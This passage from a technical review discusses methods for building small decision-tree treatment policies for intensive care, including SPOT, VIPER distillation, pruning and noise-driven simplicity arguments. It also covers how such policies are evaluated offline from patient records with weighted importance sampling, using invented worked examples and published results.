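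In each round, SPOT finds the best tree using branch-and-bound. It divides the possible trees into groups, for example by the range of a cut-off, and calculates an upper limit on the score of any tree in each group by letting every state use whichever tree in the group scores best for it. If a group's limit is below the score of the best tree found so far, SPOT discards the whole group without examining each tree. It branches only on the tests and leaf actions, so the number of variables to branch on doesn't grow with the number of states.

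If a round runs to completion, it finds the best tree for the values held fixed in that round. Xiong and colleagues prove that the process as a whole converges to the optimum, but their proof assumes that some tree of the permitted size is as good as the best unrestricted policy. The proof doesn't apply when restricting the policy to a small tree loses some value, which is when a guarantee would be most useful. In their experiments, they also took shortcuts by stopping each round after five minutes, giving all states the same weight, and leaving each part of the tree fixed with a probability of one half.

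The experiments covered nine standard problems with between 256 and 7,958 states, none of them medical. Every tree had a depth of 3, and each method had an hour. Plain SPOT beat OMDT on five problems and lost on four. Xiong and colleagues also tested SPOT starting from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes. This version won on five, tied on one and lost on three, although they describe it as consistently better. Its largest gain was on the firewire problem, where the normalised return rose from 0.05 to 0.64. A reported improvement of 506% on another problem means little, since both returns were below 0.003. On a game in which a tiger hunts an antelope, starting from OMDT's tree lowered SPOT's return from 0.84 to 0.65, below OMDT's 0.81. The two methods seem to complement each other more than either replaces the other.

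SPOT could in principle handle a hospital model with 750 states, the size of the AI Clinician's. But it would find a tree that does well in the estimated model, which may be wrong about doses that doctors rarely gave. An exact search can make this problem worse because it is better at finding a tree that does well only because of an error in the model.

### Which method suits which data

Intensive care involves many steps and many possible doses. CQI is the method best suited to its records as they are, but it has the weakest guarantee. Hyperbox search and SPOT have much stronger guarantees, but hyperbox search handles only one decision, and SPOT needs transition probabilities that hospital records supply only in part. The tree-based regimes account most carefully for why patients received the treatments they did, which makes them a better choice for illnesses with two or three decision points.

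| Method | Data needed | Guarantee | Size of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQI | Steps with state, action, reward and next state; the original version gathers them by trial and error | None that the tree is the best one | 7 to 20 nodes in RobotNav; no depth limit unless the user adds one |
| T-RL and its censored version | Full patient histories over a few stages, with no unmeasured confounding | Sound outcome estimates if either the propensity or the outcome model is right (the censored version also needs a correct censoring model); greedy splits | One tree per stage, up to a chosen depth |
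| Causal trees (DTR-CT) | The same, with one yes-or-no treatment per stage | Doubly robust, with effects estimated on separate data; no guarantee of the best tree | One tree per stage |
| Hyperbox search | One decision between two treatments; practical with about 1,000 patients | Best policy with at most M boxes on the estimated outcomes, if the search finishes | M boxes; five in the HIV example |
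| Differentiable trees | Steps as for CQI, usually from a simulator | None for the best tree, and sharpening can lose value | Chosen before training |
| SPOT | A full model with all transition probabilities | Best tree in each completed round; best overall only if a tree of that size can match the unrestricted optimum | Chosen depth; at most eight leaves in the tests |

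## Can a tree be extracted from a trained neural policy without losing what it learned?

Growing a tree directly from patient data means working out which treatments are good while also expressing those choices as a few tests. Distillation separates the two jobs. A neural network first learns which treatments to choose, and the tree is then trained only to copy its decisions. This second step is ordinary supervised learning because the network outputs an action for any state, which serves as the label.

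*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) builds on the idea that networks do better than simpler models because they are easier to train, not because they can represent more. If so, a tree may be able to represent a rule that training the tree directly could never find. Copying a network's policy into a tree often works in simulated tasks, as long as the tree can be large. It is much less certain to work when the tree must be small enough to read and the network learned from hospital records.

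### Copying the network, then running the copy

The simplest version runs the network, records the states it reaches and the actions it takes, and fits a tree to them. This goes wrong once the tree makes a mistake. The mistake can lead to states that the network never reaches, so the tree has no examples of what to do there and is likely to make another. DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", adds those examples:

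1. Run the network and record the states it reaches.
2. Label each state with the network's action.
3. Fit a tree to all the labelled states collected so far.
4. Run the tree and record the states that it reaches.
5. Label these with the network's actions, add them to the rest, and return to step 3.

After a number of rounds, the designer keeps the tree that performed best.

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, including trees, linear rules and very small networks. DAgger, with its extra rounds, did better than copying in a single pass on both groups of tasks where they compared the two methods. The copies almost always matched the original network on simple control problems, but on average they fell short of it on simulated robots and Atari games.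 Trees matched the network more often than the other kinds of copy did on the Atari games.

### Weighting mistakes by what they cost

DAgger counts every disagreement with the network equally. Bastani and colleagues give an example in which this favors the much worse of two copies. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor, and the best policy is to walk left and take an exit just before the end, for a large prize. One copy always walks left, so it agrees with the best policy at every step except the exit, which it misses, and it earns nothing. The other always walks right and disagrees at almost every step, but it reaches a prize at the right end that is nearly as large.

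Their method, VIPER, therefore uses the network's Q-values as well as its choices. It follows the DAgger loop, but before fitting each tree it resamples the collected states, drawing each one in proportion to

$$w(s) = V^{\text{net}}(s) - \min_a Q^{\text{net}}(s,a)$$

This is the difference between following the network in state s and taking the worst possible action there. The sample then contains many copies of states where a mistake would be disastrous and almost no states where any action will do. As a result, the tree uses its limited number of tests mainly on the high-stakes states.

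The justification is an identity that Bastani and colleagues prove. Ignoring discounting, the total value lost by using the tree is

$$V^{\text{net}}(s_0) - V^{\text{tree}}(s_0) = \sum_{t}\ \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \text{tree}}\Big[V^{\text{net}}(s_t) - Q^{\text{net}}\big(s_t, \pi_{\text{tree}}(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Each term is the expected return lost if the tree chooses the action at one step and the network chooses all later actions. A disagreement that does not reduce expected return adds nothing to the sum. The weight w(s) uses the worst action instead of the one the tree takes, so it is an upper limit on the loss from a mistake in that state.

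On the game Pong, with seven measurements describing the ball and paddle, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that matched the network's perfect score of 21. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for that score. VIPER needed only 127 nodes, about a sixth as many as its larger tree, to score 20. On a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes earned 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189.

None of these trees would fit on a page. VIPER was built to produce policies that software can verify, and software can handle thousands of nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can trace the path to one decision in a deep tree but can't work through the whole tree in their head. But a small tree that imitates a complex policy can perform poorly because it uses its limited capacity badly, according to *Small Decision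 Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025). It may use tests to reproduce the network's behavior when a simpler, different rule would have earned more reward.

### What hospital records can't supply

The identity above shows that distillation in a hospital requires correct Q-values and the states that the tree itself would reach.

Past records contain only states that followed clinicians' decisions, because nobody has treated patients with the tree or the network. The network can still label these states, so a tree can copy it in a single pass, but step 4 of the loop would mean treating patients with an unfinished tree. Suppose the tree gives less fluid than the network in the first four hours. The records may include few equally sick patients who had received so little fluid, so the tree's next decision would be based on very few examples. Trees that copy clinicians, like those of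 Matsson and colleagues, at least learn from states that the clinicians' decisions produced.

A simulator built from the records could be used in place of patients. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026), a theoretical paper on copying policies, notes that such a learned model helps when its data cover the expert's behaviour well enough. A network trained to improve on doctors will sometimes choose doses they rarely gave. The simulator's predictions for those doses would be guesses, as they are in ICU-Sepsis for most pairs of state and dose.

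VIPER's weights can be calculated from records, but errors in the network's estimates distort them. If all 25 doses in a state are equally good but the estimates are noisy, as in the earlier example of overestimation, the highest estimate might be 70 and the lowest 30. VIPER would then give the state a weight of 40, although the choice of dose makes no difference. CQL tends to give common doses higher values than rare ones, so with a CQL network the weight partly reflects how much more often doctors chose some doses than others.

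### How 95% agreement can hide a large loss

A tree's fidelity does not show which patients are affected when the tree and the neural policy disagree. It is still tempting to report when there is no way to run the tree, because anyone can calculate it from held-out records. The following example uses invented numbers and a single decision per patient.

Out of 1,000 sepsis patients, 950 have a 90% chance of survival on the dose the network chooses. The network gives the other 50, who are the sickest, a high dose of vasopressor, and 60% of them survive. Tree A copies the network's decision for all 950 milder cases, but it has no leaf for the sickest patients and gives them more fluid instead, so only 20% survive. Tree B copies the network for the sickest patients and all but 200 of the milder ones, who get different doses that work just as well.

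| Policy | Fidelity | Deaths per 1,000 | Value (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 100% | 115 | 77 |
| Tree A | 95% | 135 | 73 |
| Tree B | 80% | 115 | 77 |

Tree A has the higher fidelity but causes 20 more deaths. If 135 patients would also have died under the clinicians, the network's entire improvement came from the 50 sickest patients. In that case, Tree A has lost all of that improvement even though it agrees with the network 95% of the time.

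VIPER's weights would help here. On the scale from −100 to 100, the network's dose is worth 20 for the sickest patients and the extra fluid is worth −60. If fluid is the worst choice, each of these patients has a weight of 80, the difference between the two values. If the worst dose for a milder patient lowers survival from 90% to 88%, the weight is 4. The sickest patients then make up 51% of the resampled data instead of 5%, and a tree that ignored them would fit that data very badly.

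The calculation assumes that the network's Q-values are correct, but they are least reliable for these patients. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) found that its policy did poorly for patients with very high SOFA scores, which measure organ failure, and suggested that a shortage of data might be the reason. It advised that relying on the policy for these patients might be unwise. If the network is wrong about the sickest 50, Tree A could be the safer policy, so a disagreement between the two shows only that someone should look at the case.

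Fidelity of 95% is even less impressive when treatment involves many decisions. If disagreements occurred at random, only 40% of patients would get the network's treatment at all 18 steps of a 72-hour stay. Fidelity can also look high because the network chooses one action most of the time. The AI Clinician recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, so a tree that never recommended them would agree with it 70% of the time on whether to give them.

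Experiments with games confirm that a copy's fidelity to its teacher can be a poor guide to its performance. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) distilled a deep Q-network that lands a simulated spacecraft. A tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its reward, while a logistic regression agreed in 73.0% and earned 198.4%. A copy can nearly double its teacher's reward only if the teacher was weak, so disagreeing was partly an advantage here. An earlier version of the work, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026), reported a copy with 82.9% fidelity that played one game badly and another with 54.7% that beat its teacher at a different game. Qian and colleagues now treat reward as the main measure and fidelity as a secondary check. That is the right order, but they could measure reward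 by playing the game, and a treatment policy can't be tested that freely on patients.

### Cutting a large tree down to a readable one

One way to get a small tree is to distill a large one and then prune it. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) compared three ways of pruning trees of up to 1,024 leaves on ten standard control tasks. The first limits the depth, and the second removes splits in nodes where nearly all the examples already have the same action. The third runs the policy, counts how often it visits each node, and removes the least-visited nodes. It then runs the pruned tree and undoes the cut if the reward has dropped too far. The third method did best on most tasks.

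Before any pruning, the trees with up to 1,024 leaves already earned only 56% and 46% of the network's reward on two complex simulated robots. They came close to the network on most of the simpler tasks, and in one version of the spacecraft task the tree scored 233 against the network's 149. Ringer and Tokic suggest the network had overfitted.

They give detailed results for another version of the spacecraft task, with continuous controls:

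| Leaves | Reward | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 | 62.1% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 | 63.9% |

A tree with 32 leaves, which can be as shallow as depth 5, kept most of the reward. But trees about four times its size did worse, and removing one more leaf lowered the reward by 38 points. With rewards this variable, part of the 32-leaf tree's advantage may be luck, since picking the best of many pruned trees tends to favor one that scored well partly by chance. Ringer and Tokic also measured readability by the number of leaves and did not test that measure on people.

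Ringer and Tokic's method would be risky on hospital data. It cuts the least-visited nodes first, and those are the ones for unusual patients, so the leaf for the 50 sickest patients in the example above would be among the first removed. They recognise that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, so they test the reward after each cut. A hospital would have to estimate the reward from past records instead, and the estimate would be least reliable for those same patients.

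### One tree for each day

Records can replace a simulator when a policy's actions don't change the patient. *Active Feature Acquisition for Cost-Efficient Temporal Prediction with Reduced Participant Burden* (Qu, Kok and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy of this kind, which chooses the questions to ask in a diary study so that researchers can forecast an outcome without exhausting the participants. If participants answered every question in the original study, researchers can hide some of the answers to see what information a policy that asked fewer questions would have had. This assumes that people would give the same answers in a shorter survey.

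TREACT distills a neural policy called REACT into one shallow tree per occasion. It runs REACT on the training data and records which panel of questions REACT selects for each person on each occasion. The few distinct panels that REACT uses become the labels. TREACT fits the first tree to background information, applies it, and hides the answers to questions the tree didn't select. It fits each later tree to the data left by the earlier ones, so no tree can depend on an answer that wasn't collected. However, the labels show what REACT chose after its own earlier panels, which may differ from the panels the trees selected.

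In a simulation with eight occasions, trees of depth 2 did almost exactly as well as the network. Their AUROC, the probability that a forecast ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.968, compared with 0.969 for the network. The trees used an average of 18.47 questions and the network used 18.42. The simulated participants belonged to three groups that each needed different questions, and two tests are enough to separate three groups. The result shows that distillation can recover a simple rule when one exists.

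The real data came from 204 young adults who reported daily on their mood, plans and drinking for up to 120 days. The task was to forecast whether they drank. Qu and colleagues divided the diaries into ten-day windows and distilled ten trees, with depth limited in advance to 3 so that each tree would be legible on a printed page. One representative set of trees had an AUROC of 0.750 at an average cost of 42.73. Asking all 31 groups of daily questions every day would cost at least 310. At equal cost, the trees forecast less accurately than REACT, a loss Qu and colleagues describe as modest. Over most of the cost range, the trees beat both random questions and a fixed list chosen by a standard statistical method. They were tested on later periods, so the results don't show how well they would work in a new study.

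### Replacing the network or explaining it

TREACT's trees replace the network that chooses the questions, and a researcher can follow them from a printed sheet, but a second network still makes the forecast. A tree extracted from a treatment policy may also replace only part of the system, so it helps to check which decisions the tree makes.

A tree that replaces the network should be judged by its value, because patients receive the treatments it chooses, whether or not the network would have chosen them. Fidelity is the right measure when the tree only explains the network and doesn't treat anyone. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses DAgger to build an explanatory tree, which describes an agent that keeps choosing its own actions.

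*Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) trained networks to stay close to small trees, using data that included critical care and HIV. The trees agreed with the networks on 89% of examples on average. The paper considers perfect agreement undesirable, because the network should be free to depart from the tree on difficult cases. That makes sense for accuracy, but doctors are most likely to want an explanation in those same cases, where the tree fails to provide one. Software could show the tree's explanation only when both models choose the same treatment. Even then, the tree might choose the dose based on blood pressure when the network's choice depended on lactate.

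An explanation of a trained network can miss what drives its decisions if it omits some of the network's inputs. In *DeepEN*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used CQL to train a network to set calories, protein and water for tube-fed intensive-care patients, with data from 11,378 patients in MIMIC-IV. They explained the network with random forests, as Komorowski and colleagues had done for the AI Clinician, and found that body weight and the time since feeding began were the most important variables. But they had excluded earlier and cumulative feeding from the forests, to concentrate on clinically meaningful influences, although the network receives both as inputs. If the network mostly continues whatever the patient was getting before, the forests could not reveal it.

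## When must a small tree lose value, and when need it lose none?

A distilled tree can do badly because it is a poor copy of the network, or because no tree of that size could do well. Comparing the best possible small tree with the best possible policy of any kind shows how much value is lost to the size limit, apart from any copying error.

### What a few leaves can't express

A depth-3 tree has at most 8 leaves and a depth-5 tree at most 32. The research on ventilator trees allows 196 combinations of three settings, so a depth-3 tree can use at most 4% of them and a depth-5 tree at most 16%. A tree needs a depth of at least 8 to give every combination its own leaf, but a policy loses nothing by leaving out a combination that is never best for any patient. How researchers define the treatments also matters, because a leaf that sets breath volume in millilitres per kilogram of ideal body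 weight gives tall and short patients different volumes.

Trees are also poorly suited to rules that compare one measurement with another. Suppose patients should get a vasopressor when their heart rate exceeds their systolic blood pressure. On a chart with one measurement on each axis, the boundary of this rule is a slanted line. An ordinary tree compares one measurement with one cut-off at a time, so its boundaries are all vertical or horizontal, and it can only approximate the slanted line with a staircase. If the line is the diagonal of a square chart and patients are spread evenly over it, the best depth-3 tree misclassifies 6.25% of them, and the best depth-5 tree misclassifies 1.6%. Each extra level halves the error and doubles the number of leaves.

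Doctors already use the ratio of these two measurements, called the shock index. If the ratio is included as a variable, a tree can express the rule exactly with a single test. A network can form such combinations during training, but an ordinary tree can test them only if someone has added them to the variables beforehand.

A patient's history causes a similar difficulty. A tree that uses only present readings can't tell a recovering patient from a worsening one, and neither can a network with the same inputs. But some networks take the whole sequence of readings as input, which a small tree can't do. The tree needs a summary of the past as a variable, like the amount of fluid given so far in the septic shock example, and each summary uses one of its few tests.

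### Where a wrong choice costs something

None of these limits shows how much value a tree must lose. The identity behind VIPER is one form of a general result, the performance-difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved for any two policies. Take the best possible policy, with values V\* and Q\*, and a tree. Then

$$V^{*}(s_0) - V^{\text{tree}}(s_0) = \sum_{s} n_{\text{tree}}(s)\,\Big[V^{*}(s) - Q^{*}\big(s,\pi_{\text{tree}}(s)\big)\Big]$$

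Here n<sub>tree</sub>(s) is the expected number of times a patient visits state s under the tree, with later visits discounted. The bracket is the value lost by a single choice, as in VIPER's identity, and is close to zero wherever the tree's treatment is nearly as good as the best. A tree therefore loses much value only if its patients often reach states where it chooses badly, or sometimes reach ones where it chooses very badly.

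In an invented example with two states, every patient starts out steady. With fluid, 90% recover, and with a vasopressor, 85% do. The rest deteriorate and get one more treatment, after which 70% survive if given a vasopressor but only 40% if given fluid. Survival is worth 100 and death −100, without discounting.

For a deteriorating patient, a vasopressor is worth 40 and fluid is worth −20, so choosing fluid lowers the value by 60. For a steady patient, fluid is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94 and a vasopressor is worth 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 40 = 91, so choosing the vasopressor lowers the value by 3.

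| Policy | Loss | Value | Deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid if steady, vasopressor if deteriorating | 0 | 94 | 30 |
| Always vasopressor | 1 × 3 = 3 | 91 | 45 |
| Always fluid | 0.10 × 60 = 6 | 88 | 60 |
| Vasopressor if steady, fluid if deteriorating | 3 + 0.15 × 60 = 12 | 82 | 90 |

A tree with one test loses no value here. A tree with a single leaf must give some patients the wrong treatment, and it loses less by mistreating every steady patient than by mistreating the few who deteriorate. The last policy loses more than the two separate mistakes combined, because its poor first treatment sends more patients into the state where its second treatment is disastrous.

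Choosing the tree by fidelity would again give the wrong one. "Always fluid" agrees with 91% of the best policy's decisions and "always vasopressor" with 9%, yet "always vasopressor" saves 15 more lives per 1,000 patients. Xiong and colleagues give this kind of gap as a reason to optimise a small tree directly for reward.

The lemma also implies that the staircase may lose little value, because its mistakes all lie close to the slanted line, where the two treatments may be almost equally good. If the benefit of the right treatment grows in proportion to a patient's distance from the line, the depth-3 tree loses only 1.6% of what a perfect rule would gain over giving everyone the same treatment. If the wrong treatment does the same harm at any distance from the line, the loss is 12.5%.

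Small losses can still add up. A tree whose choice loses 1 point at each of the 18 steps in a 72-hour stay loses 18 points overall, which is 90 more deaths per 1,000 patients.

*Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020) estimated how often treatments are nearly tied for sepsis patients in MIMIC. With a margin of 5%, half of the states had more than one near-optimal dose, usually doses with similar amounts of fluid or of vasopressor. Healthier states had more ties than sicker ones, so a small tree would do best to use its tests on the sickest patients. But these ties are between estimated Q-values, and some are hard to believe. In one group of states, very high doses of both drugs came out about as good as no treatment, which probably reflects flaws in the estimates more than the patients' true responses.

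### Rudin's case against the trade-off

The best-known argument that readable models need not do worse is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. The claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful variables, such as age or blood pressure, rather than image pixels. On such data, Rudin argues, deep networks and large ensembles often do no better than short rule lists or logistic regression once the variables are well prepared. The shock index is an example of a well-prepared variable.

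Part of the argument is that people can improve their data when they understand a model's results. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm made at most a 1% difference on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results mattered more, because it helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions.

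Rudin's most famous example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. It needs more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences did about as well on data from one Florida county. This is weak evidence about deep learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. A 2018 competition to predict credit defaults is a closer test. The organisers asked for a black box with an explanation, but interpretable models performed just as well.

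Rudin suggests that this happens so often because of the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best. With limited data, this set may be large and varied, in which case it probably contains a simple model. Rudin considers this explanation likely but doesn't claim that every dataset works this way. Even when a simple model exists, finding it can be very hard.

Later results mostly show a small loss in performance rather than none. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model, which sums one curve per variable. This means the black box misranked 8.3% of pairs and the additive model 10%. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, in which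 decision trees and rule lists were somewhat less accurate than ensembles.

Interpretable models also behave quite differently from one another. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking among them in classification. A tree's poor result on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of how an additive model would have done on it.

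This evidence is about prediction, and treatment policies differ from predictions in two relevant ways. A wrong prediction about one patient doesn't affect the next patient's readings, whereas a wrong treatment changes the condition the policy must handle four hours later. Rudin's cycle of reading a model, fixing the data and trying again also needs a trustworthy score to show whether each change helped. Predictions have such a score because the true answer eventually appears in the records, but the records never show what would have happened under a treatment that nobody gave.

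### Noise, and too few patients

In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), Rudin and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, a simpler accurate model must exist if the Rashomon set, the set of good models, makes up a large enough share of all the models considered. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Semenova, Chen and colleagues attributed the large share to randomness in the outcomes.

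Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of patients. If each prediction scores 1 when wrong and 0 when right, the variance of the scores is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If chance then reverses one outcome in five, the same model appears wrong about 26% of patients, and the variance rises to 0.19. Scores on any one sample become less reliable, so a flexible model that looks best on the training data is more likely to owe its score to chance. A careful analyst notices the gap between training and validation scores and switches to simpler models. Semenova and colleagues simulated this process by adding noise to four real datasets and letting cross-validation choose the depth of a tree. The chosen depth fell as the noise rose. Among simpler models, a larger share is close to the best. On 14 datasets, this share shrank steadily as they increased the depth of the trees from 1 to 7.

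Medicine is one of their main examples of a noisy field, and survival in intensive care must be among its noisier outcomes, since many patients die despite the best treatment and many survive a poor one. They admit that the link from noise to larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments, and their classification results count only right and wrong answers. Even so, they call it a "false premise" that black boxes are likely to be more accurate in fields like this. Their argument doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Noise means that a simple model may do as well as anything an analyst could learn *from the data at hand*. It doesn't make the best treatment rule any simpler, and a more complex model might do better with ten times as many patients.

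Rough arithmetic shows how much the number of patients matters. With 80% survival, single outcomes on the scale from −100 to 100 have a standard deviation of 80. Suppose the AI Clinician's 17,083 sepsis admissions each involved one choice between two equally common treatments, and were divided evenly among the leaves of a tree. With 8 leaves, the difference between the two treatments in a leaf would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. With 32 leaves it would be about 7, and with 750 groups about 34. With that much noise, choosing the better-looking treatment in each group is often little better than choosing at random. A deep network faces the same problem, though less severely than a table of 750 separate groups, because it can share information between similar patients.

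Zhou, Athey and Wager (2018), in *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning*, made this argument exact for a single decision. They measure regret, here the difference in value between the learned tree and the best tree of the same depth. For depth D, p variables, d treatments and n patients, and leaving out slowly growing factors, their upper limit on regret has the form

$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; C\,\sqrt{\frac{2^{D}\,\log(p\,d)}{n}}$$

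The constant C depends on how variable the estimated outcomes are. The number of leaves, 2<sup>D</sup>, matters far more than the number of variables or treatments, which enter only through a logarithm. With the AI Clinician's 48 variables and 25 doses, the full formula implies that a depth-5 tree needs about four and a half times as many patients as a depth-3 tree for the same guarantee, and a depth-8 tree about 40 times as many.

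Only these proportions are useful, because with the published constants the limit on a depth-3 tree's loss stays above the largest possible loss until there are more than three million patients. Zhou and colleagues say the constants could be tightened. The result also assumes no unmeasured confounding. Zhou and colleagues add that the signals in real data are often so weak that learning them typically takes more than hundreds of thousands of data points, far more than the number of admissions in any of the sepsis studies.

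The formula compares a learned tree with the best tree of the same depth, so it leaves out any gap between that best tree and the best policy. A learned tree's full loss is the sum of the two gaps. Suppose the best depth-3 tree is 4 points short of the best policy, and the tree learned from the records is another 3 points short. A network that could represent the best policy would still do worse if noise in the records left it 10 points short. With enough patients, the network's loss would shrink towards zero, but the tree would remain at least 4 points short.

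### Small trees on robot tasks

Small trees do much worse on standard benchmarks for offline learning. In *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Polenciuc (2025) tested trees on nine tasks with simulated running and hopping robots, and compared them with XGBoost, an ensemble that adds up the outputs of 1,000 trees of depth 6. Each model learned from recorded runs to predict the robot's next action from its current state, the time step and the "return-to-go" (the reward the robot should still try to collect). A score of 100 corresponds to an expert controller.

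| Policy | Average score | Share of the ensemble's score |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree, up to 8 leaves | 8.0 | 10% |
| Single tree, up to 32 leaves | 10.7 | 14% |
| Single tree, up to 1,024 leaves | 29.3 | 38% |
| Single tree, no limit on leaves | 63.6 | 83% |
| Ensemble of 1,000 trees | 76.8 | 100% |

Trees small enough to read lost nearly all their performance. Trees with no size limit did reasonably well and beat the ensemble on one hopping task, 79.9 to 66.0, but nobody could audit them by hand. Their scores were also erratic. One of them scored 113.5 when Polenciuc set the initial return-to-go to 0.90, and the same tree scored 58.6 at 0.85. The averages in the table use the best setting for each run, so they overstate every model's performance.

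Rudin asked whether it is fair to judge interpretable models by CART, a tree-growing method from 1984, and Polenciuc's single trees are CART trees. CART chooses splits greedily, and here it chose them to predict the recorded actions. The performance-difference lemma implies that a small tree should instead use its splits where mistakes lose the most value. The best possible 8-leaf tree for these tasks could therefore score well above 8.0, though reaching 76.8 would require a very large improvement.

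The tasks are also close to a worst case for small trees. The robots have three or six joints, and a controller must set a force for each joint at each of up to a thousand steps. An 8-leaf tree has only eight fixed sets of forces to choose from. In the hopping and walking tasks, a fall ends the run, so one bad choice can lose all the remaining reward. Sepsis care has 25 coarse doses and 18 steps in 72 hours, and many of the doses may be nearly equal in value. Its outcomes are also far noisier than a simulator's, which weakens whatever advantage a complex model has.

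In other respects, patients are harder for a small tree than robots are. A patient's readings leave out much of the illness and its history, whereas the simulated robot's state includes everything that determines its next movement. Patients also differ in age, organs and other diseases, while every run uses the same robot. And a tree with no leaf for the sickest patients could lose most of the available benefit, as Tree A did in the earlier example. The robot results are good evidence that small trees can lose a lot of value, but we can't tell from them how much one would lose on a ward.

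## How can two policies be compared when neither has treated a patient?

Polenciuc could score a tree by letting it control a simulated robot. Nobody can test a treatment policy this way on a ward, so researchers must estimate its value from the records of patients whom doctors treated in their own way. The three main methods are reweighting the recorded patients, fitting Q-values for the new policy, and simulating patients with a model learned from the records.

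In May 2018, some months before the AI Clinician was published, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues warned in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that the way researchers summarise a patient's history, the variance of such estimates and confounding can all give a misleading picture of a policy. Three of the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, co-wrote the paper.

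### Weighted importance sampling

Importance sampling gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment is what the new policy would have chosen. Each patient's weight is a product with one ratio per decision:

$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T_i} \frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}$$

Here π is the target policy and π<sub>b</sub> the behaviour policy. Suppose the target policy always gives fluid in a state where doctors gave it half the time. The ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 for a patient who got fluid there, so that patient also represents a similar patient who got something else. The ratio is 0 for a patient who didn't get fluid, which removes that patient's whole record.

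The weighted version of the method multiplies each patient's return G<sub>i</sub> by this weight and divides by the sum of the weights:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Dividing by the number of patients instead would give an unbiased estimate, but one that varies far more from sample to sample.

The method needs no model of how patients respond to treatment, but like the tree-based regimes, it assumes positivity and no unmeasured confounding. Researchers also have to estimate the doctors' probabilities by behaviour cloning, and errors in these estimates multiply across decisions. If the true probability of a choice is 0.8 but the model estimates 0.7 for some patients, their weights will be 11 times too large after 18 matching decisions. Volkers, Smit and Krijthe, in *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*, therefore want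 researchers to check calibration routinely, meaning that when the model gives a treatment a 70% chance, doctors should have chosen it about 70% of the time.

### How many patients are left

Most records drop out when a policy's choices often differ from the doctors'. The standard errors below are for 2,000 patients and a policy that assigns a single treatment to each state. They are on the scale from −100 to 100 and assume that 80% of patients survive.

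| Chance of a match at each decision | Decisions per patient | Patients who match throughout | Standard error of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 31 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 524 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 36 | 13 |

With four-hour steps, one day of treatment involves six decisions and three days involve 18. A policy that agrees with doctors on 80% of decisions is therefore about as hard to evaluate over three days as one that agrees on 50% is over one day.

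In this example all the matching patients have equal weights, so it is enough to count them. When the weights differ, researchers calculate the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Three patients with weights of 8, 1 and 1 have an effective sample size of 100/66, or about 1.5.

Volkers and colleagues at Delft University of Technology used records from 7,281 ventilated patients in MIMIC-IV to learn 40 policies for driving pressure, the pressure difference that inflates the lungs. They learned each policy from a different random split of the data. The best one seemed to improve on clinicians, but the estimates had a standard deviation of 53 across the 40 policies, on a scale from −100 to 100, and nearly half showed no improvement. For one policy with a high estimate, two of the 1,457 test patients accounted for 71% of the weight, which alone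 keeps the effective sample size below 4. The learned policy and the clinicians agreed on the best action in only 17% of states.

Choosing the highest of many such estimates makes the problem worse. Suppose 40 policies are all as good as the doctors, with a true value of 60, and each estimate comes from its own 31 matching patients. The highest estimate will then average about 88. Volkers and colleagues say that Komorowski and colleagues' sepsis study and a similar study of ventilators drew their conclusions from a policy chosen because its estimate was the highest.

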